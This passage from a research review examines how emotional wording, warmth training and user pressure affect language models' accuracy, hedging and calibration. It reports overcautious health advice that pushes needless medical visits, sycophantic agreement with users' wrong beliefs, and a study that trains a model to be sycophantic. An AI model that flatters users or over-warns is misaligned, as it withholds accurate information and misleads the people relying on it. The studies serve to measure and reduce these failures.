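Emotional wording can change the advice as well. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' accounts to sound more emotional or more anxious. Five models, none of them recent, then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or a referral. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians in 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10 points with the emotional versions. Most of the models already recommended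 unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse.

That effect is much larger than the one or two points typical of emotional prompts. But most of those experiments added a sentence without changing the question, whereas this one reworded the symptoms, which may have altered the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the rewriting hadn't changed the physicians' majority decision. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across changes to tone and to the patient's gender.

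### When fewer caveats help

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that overcautious health answers harm users, especially those with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone who worries about a tiny risk may take "monitor your symptoms" as a sign that the danger is real. That worry can lead to needless tests, damaging amounts of cleaning, or avoiding clinics for fear of contamination. They also object that such caution often protects the company from liability at the user's expense. They cite research suggesting that 30% to 50% of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety.

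Guo and colleagues tested three chatbots on 21 questions based on the worries of two authors who have or had OCD. In one question, a dog has passed close by and the user isn't sure whether it touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin that the dog's saliva might have reached and contacting medical authorities at once. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk of rabies was very low. Overall, Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. The test is small, one author did most of the labelling, and a second rater's labels agreed only moderately with theirs. The researchers didn't check whether the less cautious chatbots would miss real emergencies.

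The obvious objection is that a less cautious model could miss emergencies, which can kill, while an unneeded appointment usually takes an afternoon. Guo and colleagues reply that a model can be less cautious about negligible risks without being less cautious about serious ones. That requires better judgement about which risks are serious, and current tools can both underestimate and overestimate urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The tool also recommended a doctor's visit in almost 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, according to *ChatGPT Health*, a heise online news article about the test. Making such a tool uniformly more or less cautious would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

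The exact rates are uncertain. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that in a replication with six frontier models, the rate of missed emergencies depended heavily on the answer format. But there is evidence that overcaution affects what people decide. In a randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants correctly identified 16.3% of self-care cases before using ChatGPT and 8.1% afterwards. With a dedicated symptom-checking app, the figure rose from 13.1% to 36.9%.

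Dropping a caveat helps when the caveat would be the same whatever the answer, as with "I'm not a doctor". Developers seem to have removed many such disclaimers. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. The paper treats the decline as a safety problem and calls for mandatory disclaimers.

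General warnings can reduce excessive trust, but they don't necessarily help people decide when to rely on a chatbot. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a standard disclaimer and others a fuller account of the risks. The fuller account lowered trust in chatbots for health information, but it didn't make people more confident about when to use them.

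A caveat is worth keeping if it mentions something that could change the answer. "Your risk is practically zero unless the dog bit or scratched you" is more direct than Gemini's reply and shows the user which fact matters. A flat "No, don't worry" may not be the best answer even when it is true. Guo and colleagues count direct reassurance as neither good nor bad, because it can bring brief relief but hinder recovery from an anxiety disorder.

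### Why placement matters more than quantity

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to hedges on right and wrong statements. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells GPT-4.1 which piece to place but can't see the board. In the recordings they chose, the model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The 210 participants read the exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or to question or change it. Some saw the board. The others saw one of four versions of the model's messages:

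| Model's message | How confident it sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original plus a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description plus hedges where the model reported uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare the piece with the instruction. The description disclosed a relevant fact without adding hedges or making the model sound less confident.

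For the third version, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves was 34%, down from 59% when the same moves had only a description. Acceptance of right moves went from 79% to 74%, which is not a significant difference.

No answer key is available in real use, so the last version placed hedges according to GPT-4.1's self-reported uncertainty. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. This is hardly better than choosing moves at random, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. On the 13 right moves, the hedge cut acceptance from 87% to 49%, but that is a small sample, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test the drop for significance. On the 29 wrong moves, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant.

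The two hedged versions sounded about equally unsure but led to very different decisions. Out of 100 moves, 36 of them right, participants would make about 67 good decisions (accepting a right move or stopping a wrong one) with the well-placed hedges, compared with about 54 with the model's own hedges and 56 with no hedges. Participants judged recordings of a game with nothing at stake, so these effect sizes may not carry over to medical or legal advice.

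More detailed signals of uncertainty don't always help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing people the uncertainty of individual tokens made them agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors.

People can learn with practice to correct for an AI that is always overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from an AI's confidence score whether its answer was right, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Even those reversed scores were informative once someone had worked out the pattern, whereas hedges unrelated to errors have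 no pattern to learn. Chatbot users also seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right.

Models often misplace the hedges they add without being asked. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, and 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a real but weak sign of error.

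Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, but these wrong answers contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

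## Warmth, closeness and agreement with the user

Some people who recommend a friendly tone say that a model answers more openly when the user isn't criticising or pressing it, even if the tone doesn't make it better informed. If they are right, a calm user would see fewer defensive hedges. But a model could also drop a hedge because a friendly user seems to want agreement.

### The case for calm and kindness

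In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Raeva, a psychological counsellor and quality-assurance professional, describes long conversations with several models. The replies become more nuanced and reflective when Raeva writes with curiosity and "steady, calm attention", and without a task to complete. Raeva calls this "bilateral relational presence" and says that it seems to encourage "more direct, less performative answers", which might matter for tests of honesty.

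The post describes these as "early, personal observations" and not a formal study. It gives no scores or comparison prompts, and Raeva asks readers how to design a measurable study. The conversations also differ from ordinary ones in more than tone, because the model has no question to answer. It therefore has few facts to hedge and could sound more direct for that reason alone.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, gave advice that people often cite in support of kindness. In a November 2024 interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as part of *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, she suggested that users whose prompts fail should "try to have empathy for the model" and reread the prompt as if seeing it for the first time. Her example was a model that picks the wrong programming language because the user never named one. Empathy here is a way to find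 unclear instructions, and a curt user could do it as well as an affectionate one.

The IBTimes UK article *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'* attributes a stronger claim to Askell, that harsh criticism makes Claude hedge, apologise too much and agree by default, while a calm correction avoids this. It also reports that she advises users to give the model explicit permission to disagree. The article paraphrases all this advice and doesn't quote her on disagreement.

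Accounts of her views also conflict. The article applies her phrase "criticism spirals" to conversations with harsh users. TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare* (2025), a summary of a question-and-answer session, says that she saw these spirals when models talked to each other. Both link the problem to newer models being trained on online complaints about older ones.

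Askell, who has talked with Claude far more than most people have, defends this kind of evidence. She argued on the podcast that a hundred well-chosen questions can reveal more about a model than thousands of slight variations on one question. This is a good reason to use conversations to discover patterns, but a weaker reason to trust them to measure small effects. She also said that users sometimes complained that Claude had become less intelligent when she knew that neither the model nor its standing instructions had changed. She thought those users had probably been unlucky with a few prompts, and a good answer after a kind prompt could also be due to luck.

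Her own reasons for kindness have little to do with accuracy. In *A New Kind of Entity*, a transcript of an interview with the journalist Eric Newcomer, she says that unkindness is bad for the person who practises it, and that future models may resent how people treated earlier ones. She also recalls a session in which Claude said it was done for the night. She later realised that its saved notes described her as someone who treats Claude "like a respected colleague". The note may well have changed what Claude wrote, but nothing in the story suggests that Claude's data analysis got better or worse.

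*Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, a Substack post prompted by Anthropic's research on internal representations of emotion, reports an informal experiment of 500 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The author worded the same five tasks in seven tones. Every answer was correct, so the tasks were too easy to show any effect on accuracy.

The post provides some evidence about defensiveness. In 100 trials with a hostile prompt, neither model apologised. Opus added more caveats and explanation after hostile prompts, which fits part of the claim that IBTimes UK reports. But these were single messages, and Raeva and Askell were talking about longer conversations.

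One flattering prompt told the model that it was the best at this and added "I trust your judgment completely". On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, Opus's plan was 0.42 times as long as its code, compared with 0.60 after a neutral prompt. Sonnet's ratio rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Each figure probably rests on only five or ten answers, and a shorter plan isn't necessarily a worse one. Still, the Opus result doesn't support the idea that expressing trust makes a model think harder.

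### Training a model to be warm

The most thorough experiment on warmth changed the model's tone as well as the user's. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher compared five models with versions they had trained to be warmer. The five were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

The training data came from 1,617 donated conversations containing 3,667 ChatGPT replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The warmer style included expressions of empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and validation of the user's feelings. The team then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models' answers sounded warmer than the original models' answers.

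Both versions of each model then wrote free-text answers to questions with known answers. There were 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a test of disinformation. The warm models made more mistakes on all four:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation (MASK) | 5.4 |
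| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. This is a large change compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The average relative increase was 60%. The paper's abstract lists increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.

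Training a model to be warm can also damage it in unrelated ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models' general abilities and safeguards. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer answers contained slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points for every 100 characters, so the difference in length would explain about half a point. After the team adjusted for length, warmth still raised errors by 6.99 points.

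The most informative control trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with colder replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. So the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors, although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

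The cold models learned to be direct and mostly kept their accuracy, so a direct style need not come with more mistakes. This matters to people who want fewer caveats, but the experiment does not show whether the models' directness matched how often they were right.

Finally, the team told three of the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. This also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent across models and tests. The largest losses, of up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when the user also stated a wrong belief. The instructions went into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for the model. A user who asks a chatbot to "talk to me like a caring friend" is doing something similar, though the effect may not be exactly the same.

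None of this measures calibration, because the team scored the models' accuracy but not their confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 85%, and warmth training lowers its accuracy to 73%. If its confidence stays at 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 12. If its confidence falls to 78%, the gap stays at 5 points. The first outcome seems more likely, since models often state high confidence whatever their accuracy, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

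The team also excluded from scoring any reply in which a model said it couldn't answer, except on the disinformation test, where a refusal counted as correct. The error rates therefore don't measure whether warmth made the models more or less willing to say "I don't know".

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and candour conflict. The people who rate answers during training may also reward a kind answer over a correct one. If either is right, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might help a model learn to combine warmth with candour, though nobody yet knows whether this would work.

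### When the user is sad, admiring or close

In the same experiment, the team also added a first-person statement to each question. The statement expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model, or high or low stakes. The team then compared the error rates of the warm and original models again.

| Statement added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
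| Happiness, sadness or anger, averaged | 8.87 |
| Sadness alone | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes, averaged | 7.42 |
| Closeness, admiration or superiority, averaged | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference alone | 5.24 |

Sadness widened the gap the most, by 60%. Someone who confides in a companionship app when they're sad may therefore be especially likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model. Happiness, anger and statements of closeness didn't significantly change the gap.

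The table shows how much worse the warm models were than the originals. That gap can shrink even when both get worse, so the smaller gap after admiration doesn't mean that admiration improved the answers. Suppose admiration raised the original model's error rate from 20% to 23% and the warm model's from 27.4% to 28.2%. The gap would fall from 7.4 points to 5.2. Likewise, closeness didn't change how many errors warmth training added, but that result doesn't show how closeness affects a model without warmth training.

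There is therefore little evidence on whether a message like the tenant's "You know me better than anyone" affects accuracy, and even less on whether it affects calibration. Searches have found no experiment that measures calibration when a user writes as if to a close friend or partner. In the two closest experiments, Ulmer and colleagues put models in social roles such as employee and boss, and Zhang and colleagues praised them, but neither experiment tested affection.

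Research on AI companionship mostly measures behaviour other than calibration. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to users who treat them as companions, scores replies for traits such as resisting personification and setting boundaries. A model could set boundaries well and still be overconfident about factual questions. When users wrote about intimacy, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of four models to resist being personified and to direct the user towards other people. When users disclosed vulnerabilities, it was among the least likely to reinforce boundaries. The same model can thus respond quite differently to affection and distress, which is a reason to test them separately.

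### Agreeing with a wrong belief

Much of the worry about relational framing concerns agreement with the user. A tenant who writes warmly may also write "I'm sure I'll get it all back", and a sycophantic model may agree. Patel and colleagues' results on positive prompts and flattering feedback support this worry, though not consistently.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by adding a wrong answer to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in this case, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. When the user expressed neither a wrong belief nor an emotion, the gap was 6.8 points in this analysis.

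The models answered every question with and without the wrong belief, so the researchers could separate agreement from ignorance. A question that a model gets wrong both times raises both error rates equally. The difference between the rates can grow only when a model gets a question wrong after the user suggests a wrong answer but right otherwise. So of the 11 extra points, about 7 were mistakes that the warm models would have made anyway, and about 4 came from agreeing with the user more often than the original models did.

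These models date from 2024. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied user pressure instead of the model's warmth. Each conversation began with a plain question. Over the next three messages, the user argued for a particular answer, with statements such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". If the question had a known answer, the user argued for a wrong one.

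Some users only repeated themselves. Others added a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, or an emotion, such as joy or despair. Every version used the same words to push the answer. The models ended up endorsing the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, and slightly less often in those with an emotional opening.

The kind of question mattered far more than the tone:

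| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes many clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

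Models accepted the user's wrong answer more often when it was hard to check. On the hardest puzzles, models accepted it in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves, but in only 3.5% when they could. Yang and colleagues ran these trials with extended reasoning switched off. When they set it to the maximum in Claude and GPT, agreement on the hardest puzzles fell to zero in both models, from 19.2% in one and 12.5% in the other.

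A model that can't solve a puzzle is right to be unsure, but it should report that doubt instead of endorsing the user's answer. The tenant's question is more like a hard puzzle than an established fact, because the model hasn't seen the lease and can't check the claim about it. Yang and colleagues recorded which answer each model endorsed but not how confidently, so their figures measure agreement rather than calibration. None of their emotional openings expressed affection for the model.

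This makes the advice to permit disagreement more plausible than the advice to be kind, since permitting disagreement addresses agreement directly. But it is an instruction about the content of the answer, much like "no caveats", and it could make a model contradict a user who is right. Askell described that trade-off on the Lex Fridman Podcast. She said Claude accepted correction "probably a little bit too much", and users could sometimes get it to retract things it was fairly confident about. But she thought a model that wrongly insists on its own answer is much more annoying.

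As a simpler precaution, Yang and colleagues recommend asking the question without attaching a preferred answer. "Will I get my deposit back?" gives a sycophantic model less to agree with than "I'll get my deposit back, won't I?"

### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model can become more confident after a user agrees with it without being sycophantic. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the landlord will keep the deposit, and the tenant then predicts that the landlord will keep it. If the tenant is right about such questions 70% of the time, the model should raise its estimate. Multiplying the original odds of 60/40 by 70/30 gives odds of 3.5, or a probability of 78%. If the tenant is right only half the time, the estimate should stay at 60%.

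A model that moves to 78% for both tenants would be well calibrated with the first and 18 points overconfident with the second. Agreement can therefore distort confidence even if the model's answer never changes. Counting only changed answers would miss this distortion, while treating every rise in confidence as sycophancy would misclassify the justified rise with the first tenant.

Sicilia and colleagues (2024) examined sycophancy and uncertainty estimates together. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) present a method for telling the two cases apart. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome under three prompts. The first contains only some evidence. The second adds that an unnamed person believes the outcome will occur. The third replaces that person with "I", so that the belief is the user's.

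The unnamed person's opinion is the control. If a model treats opinions as evidence, its estimate should move when someone else holds the opinion too. Only the additional movement when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy:

$$\text{sycophantic shift} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{evidence, user's belief}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{evidence, third party's belief})$$

Suppose a model is told only that the landlord has already found a new tenant, and it estimates a 60% chance of a full refund. The estimate rises to 65% when the prompt mentions that someone expects a full refund, and to 80% when that person is the user. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 20 points to sycophancy, but Atwell and colleagues' method would attribute only the 15 points between 65% and 80%.

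As Atwell and colleagues note, a control prompt that mentions only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it. Some sycophancy could then affect the control too, and the method would underestimate sycophancy. The method could also overestimate it. A tenant has probably read the lease, while an unnamed person may know nothing about it, so a sensible adviser would give the tenant's opinion more weight. This matters less for the study's tasks, which are to predict how a negotiation will end and to judge whether an action is moral or a custom is acceptable in a given country.

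A further measure tests whether a model's estimate follows from its own earlier ones. The researchers ask for the probability of the outcome $X$ before any evidence, and for the probability of seeing the evidence $E$ if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that the model ought to reach:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,\bigl(1 - P(X)\bigr)}$$

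Suppose the model first estimated a 40% chance of a full refund. It also estimated that the landlord would have found a new tenant in 60% of cases that end in a full refund and 20% of those that don't. If the landlord has found a new tenant, the formula gives a 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%, chance of a full refund. The model's estimate of 60% was 7 points too low, and the 80% it gave an optimistic tenant was 13 points too high.

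Sycophancy can also make a model look more rational. If the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence and said 45%, a user who pushed it to 60% would bring it closer to the rational answer of 67%. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. If the user were pessimistic, sycophancy would move the estimate further from 67%.

Researchers found sycophantic shifts across several models and all three tasks. In most models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, sycophancy significantly increased the error. Training that rewarded estimates close to the Bayesian answer reduced both the sycophantic shift and the error.

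Because the method needs no correct answers, it works for moral questions and others where nobody can score accuracy. But a model can be consistent without being calibrated. If the tenant's model had started from a badly mistaken estimate of 40%, its 67% could follow from Bayes' rule and still be far from how often tenants in this position get a full refund.

### Calibration after training for agreement

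*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic by rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model gained one point for agreeing and lost one for contradicting. It also gained 0.2 for hedging and up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then measured its calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy |
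|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE rose by 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The margin of error on the sycophantic model's score was several times as large (95% interval 0.082 to 0.135). Sahoo says the effect isn't significant and uses "collapse" to describe where the trend might lead with stronger training.

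The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless either. The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training and seems to have resisted the change. The test also measured internal confidence, and rewards for confident wording could make a model sound much surer without changing its internal confidence. The exam questions didn't test how a user's opinion affects the model's confidence, where sycophancy should do the most damage.

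Sahoo also reports that after a standard mathematical correction, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, slightly worse than the 0.037 of the model trained on trivia, and suggests that the correction can't repair some of the damage. But the untrained model had an ECE of 0.060 after the same correction. By that comparison, the corrected sycophantic model was better calibrated than the model it came from, so these figures are poor evidence of lasting damage.

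A reward for hedging can also encourage a model to answer "You may well be right, although some sources differ" when it has the information to correct the user. These hedges don't reflect real doubt about the facts. Sycophancy can therefore add hedges when the user is wrong and remove them when the model has information that casts doubt on something the user wants to hear. In a simple count of hedges, these would look like opposite effects, although both withhold the model's information from the user.

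### Agreement in real conversations

Laboratory tests push models much harder than most users do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some idea of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

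An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the guidance conversations for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or failure to maintain a position when challenged. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Although relationship conversations made up only 12% of the total, these percentages imply that they were about a third of the sycophantic ones.

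"Relationships" here means the user's relationships with other people. The figures show agreement in conversations where people are likely to write emotionally and nobody can look up the right answer, but not what happens when a user expresses closeness to Claude. Yang and colleagues similarly found the highest rates of agreement on personal choices, although their 77% came from users who pushed for endorsement three times.

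Many of Anthropic's examples are also failures to express uncertainty. In one, the model agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. The partner's account is missing, just as the tenant's lease was. A well-calibrated reply could be kind about the user's distress and still mention that gap. But Anthropic couldn't measure calibration in these conversations because it couldn't find out who was right.

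Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user objected to what it had written, and in 9% of the others. Users objected in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because people may object more often on subjects where Claude is already inclined to agree, and the grader may make mistakes.

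Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for newer models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict when the user objected. Opus 4.7 maintained that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic can't say how much of the overall improvement came from the practice scenarios, because much else changed between the models.

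## What changes inside the model

If the tenant's affectionate opening produces a more confident answer, it may have changed how the model worked on the question or only how it worded the answer. Researchers can investigate which happened by recording a model's internal activity and then altering it. They have done this for emotional tone, confidence and hedging, mostly in separate experiments.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

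A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, a pattern that grows stronger when the concept is relevant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in unemotional text. This gave them one direction, or vector, per emotion.

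The vectors respond to more than emotional words, so their activity can differ from the tone of the text. In one prompt, a user feels "really great" after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

An active vector might still have no effect on the answer. If a user shares good news and Claude replies cheerfully, the news could explain both the "happy" activity and the reply. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which adds a vector $v$ to the model's activity $h$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

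$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the vector. The prompt stays the same, so if the output changes, the added activity caused it.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tried this on Claude's preferences among 64 activities. Claude tended to prefer activities that made the "blissful" vector more active (a correlation of 0.71). Steering with that vector raised an activity's preference score by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

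They also found that emotion vectors influence sycophancy. *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post about the study, explains that positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" were associated with more sycophancy, and that suppressing them reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher. This fits the behavioural evidence that warm models agree more often with users' mistakes. The researchers call such effects "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

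Steering with emotions also affects other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in all nine models it tested. But positive emotion does not always increase agreement. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3.1-8B along two directions, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense it is. On political questions, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% when steered toward more intensity, and 61% when steered toward less.

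Pleasantness had less consistent effects. On questions about language-processing research, agreement fell from 97% to 91% when the team made the emotion more negative, and to 85% when they made it more positive. Shifting the model in random directions hardly changed agreement, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the drops.

### How much a sentence can do

Steering can change a model's activity much more than a sentence of text would. In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as large as the model's average activity in the same layers. Their result shows what strong emotional activity can do, but not how much emotional activity a warm prompt produces.

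Prompts have some effect on these vectors. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" vector stayed more active in the "good" version as the model read the description, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. An affectionate opening could also change the model's activity while it reads the tenant's question. The comparison is imperfect, though, because affection for the model has no bearing on a deposit, unlike the state of a marriage on advice about an anniversary party.

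Claude's emotional activity before a reply can also differ from the user's emotion. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. Emotional activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activity just before the reply. The "loving" vector rose before all eight replies, even when the user had complained that Claude's last response was useless. Since that vector rises anyway, affection from the tenant may add little.

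Sun and colleagues found that negative emotional sentences in a prompt shifted Llama's internal activity towards less pleasant and less intense emotion. The sentence that caused the largest shift also raised refusals by 30%. The sentence could have caused both effects separately, so this doesn't prove that the shift caused the increase in refusals.

Strong steering can change whether a model gets the answer right. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B while it worked on logic, programming and mathematics. A moderate increase in emotional intensity improved its success rate by 4.7% over the neutral setting, while extreme settings lowered it. On the logic questions, the gap between the best and worst settings for pleasantness was 34% of the average score, compared with 3.4% when the team steered with randomly chosen features.

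Negative settings also left more answers unfinished or unreadable, so some of those losses may not reflect worse reasoning. The effects are also much larger than those of ordinary emotional prompts. When Zhao and colleagues put an emotional outburst before a question, accuracy usually changed only slightly.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude's emotion vectors affect its output without reorganising the processing that produces it. Human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas a language model performs the same sequence of computations for every token. If they are right, a warm prompt is unlikely to make a model concentrate harder in the way an encouraged person might.

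Their argument is based on the model's design, because Anthropic's experiments didn't measure attention or effort. A fixed sequence of computations can still process information differently when its inputs change, and the results from Qwen3-8B suggest that strong emotional steering can affect more than wording. So the argument makes it less plausible that a warm prompt improves reasoning, but doesn't rule it out.

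### Confidence and the decision to answer

Declining to answer goes one step further than hedging. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's internal confidence controls its decision to answer or decline. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

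In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. The team took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's internal confidence and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly.

In the second phase, the models could decline to answer. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It declined mainly when its confidence had been low in the first phase. Each increase of 0.1 in confidence reduced the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or any other factor the team tested.

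The third phase used steering to test whether confidence causes the decision. The team took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, half with high confidence and half with low, and used the difference in average activity as a confidence vector. Then they steered the model on 500 other questions:

| Steering in Gemma 3 27B | Questions declined | Accuracy when it answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
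|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 14 |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 43 |

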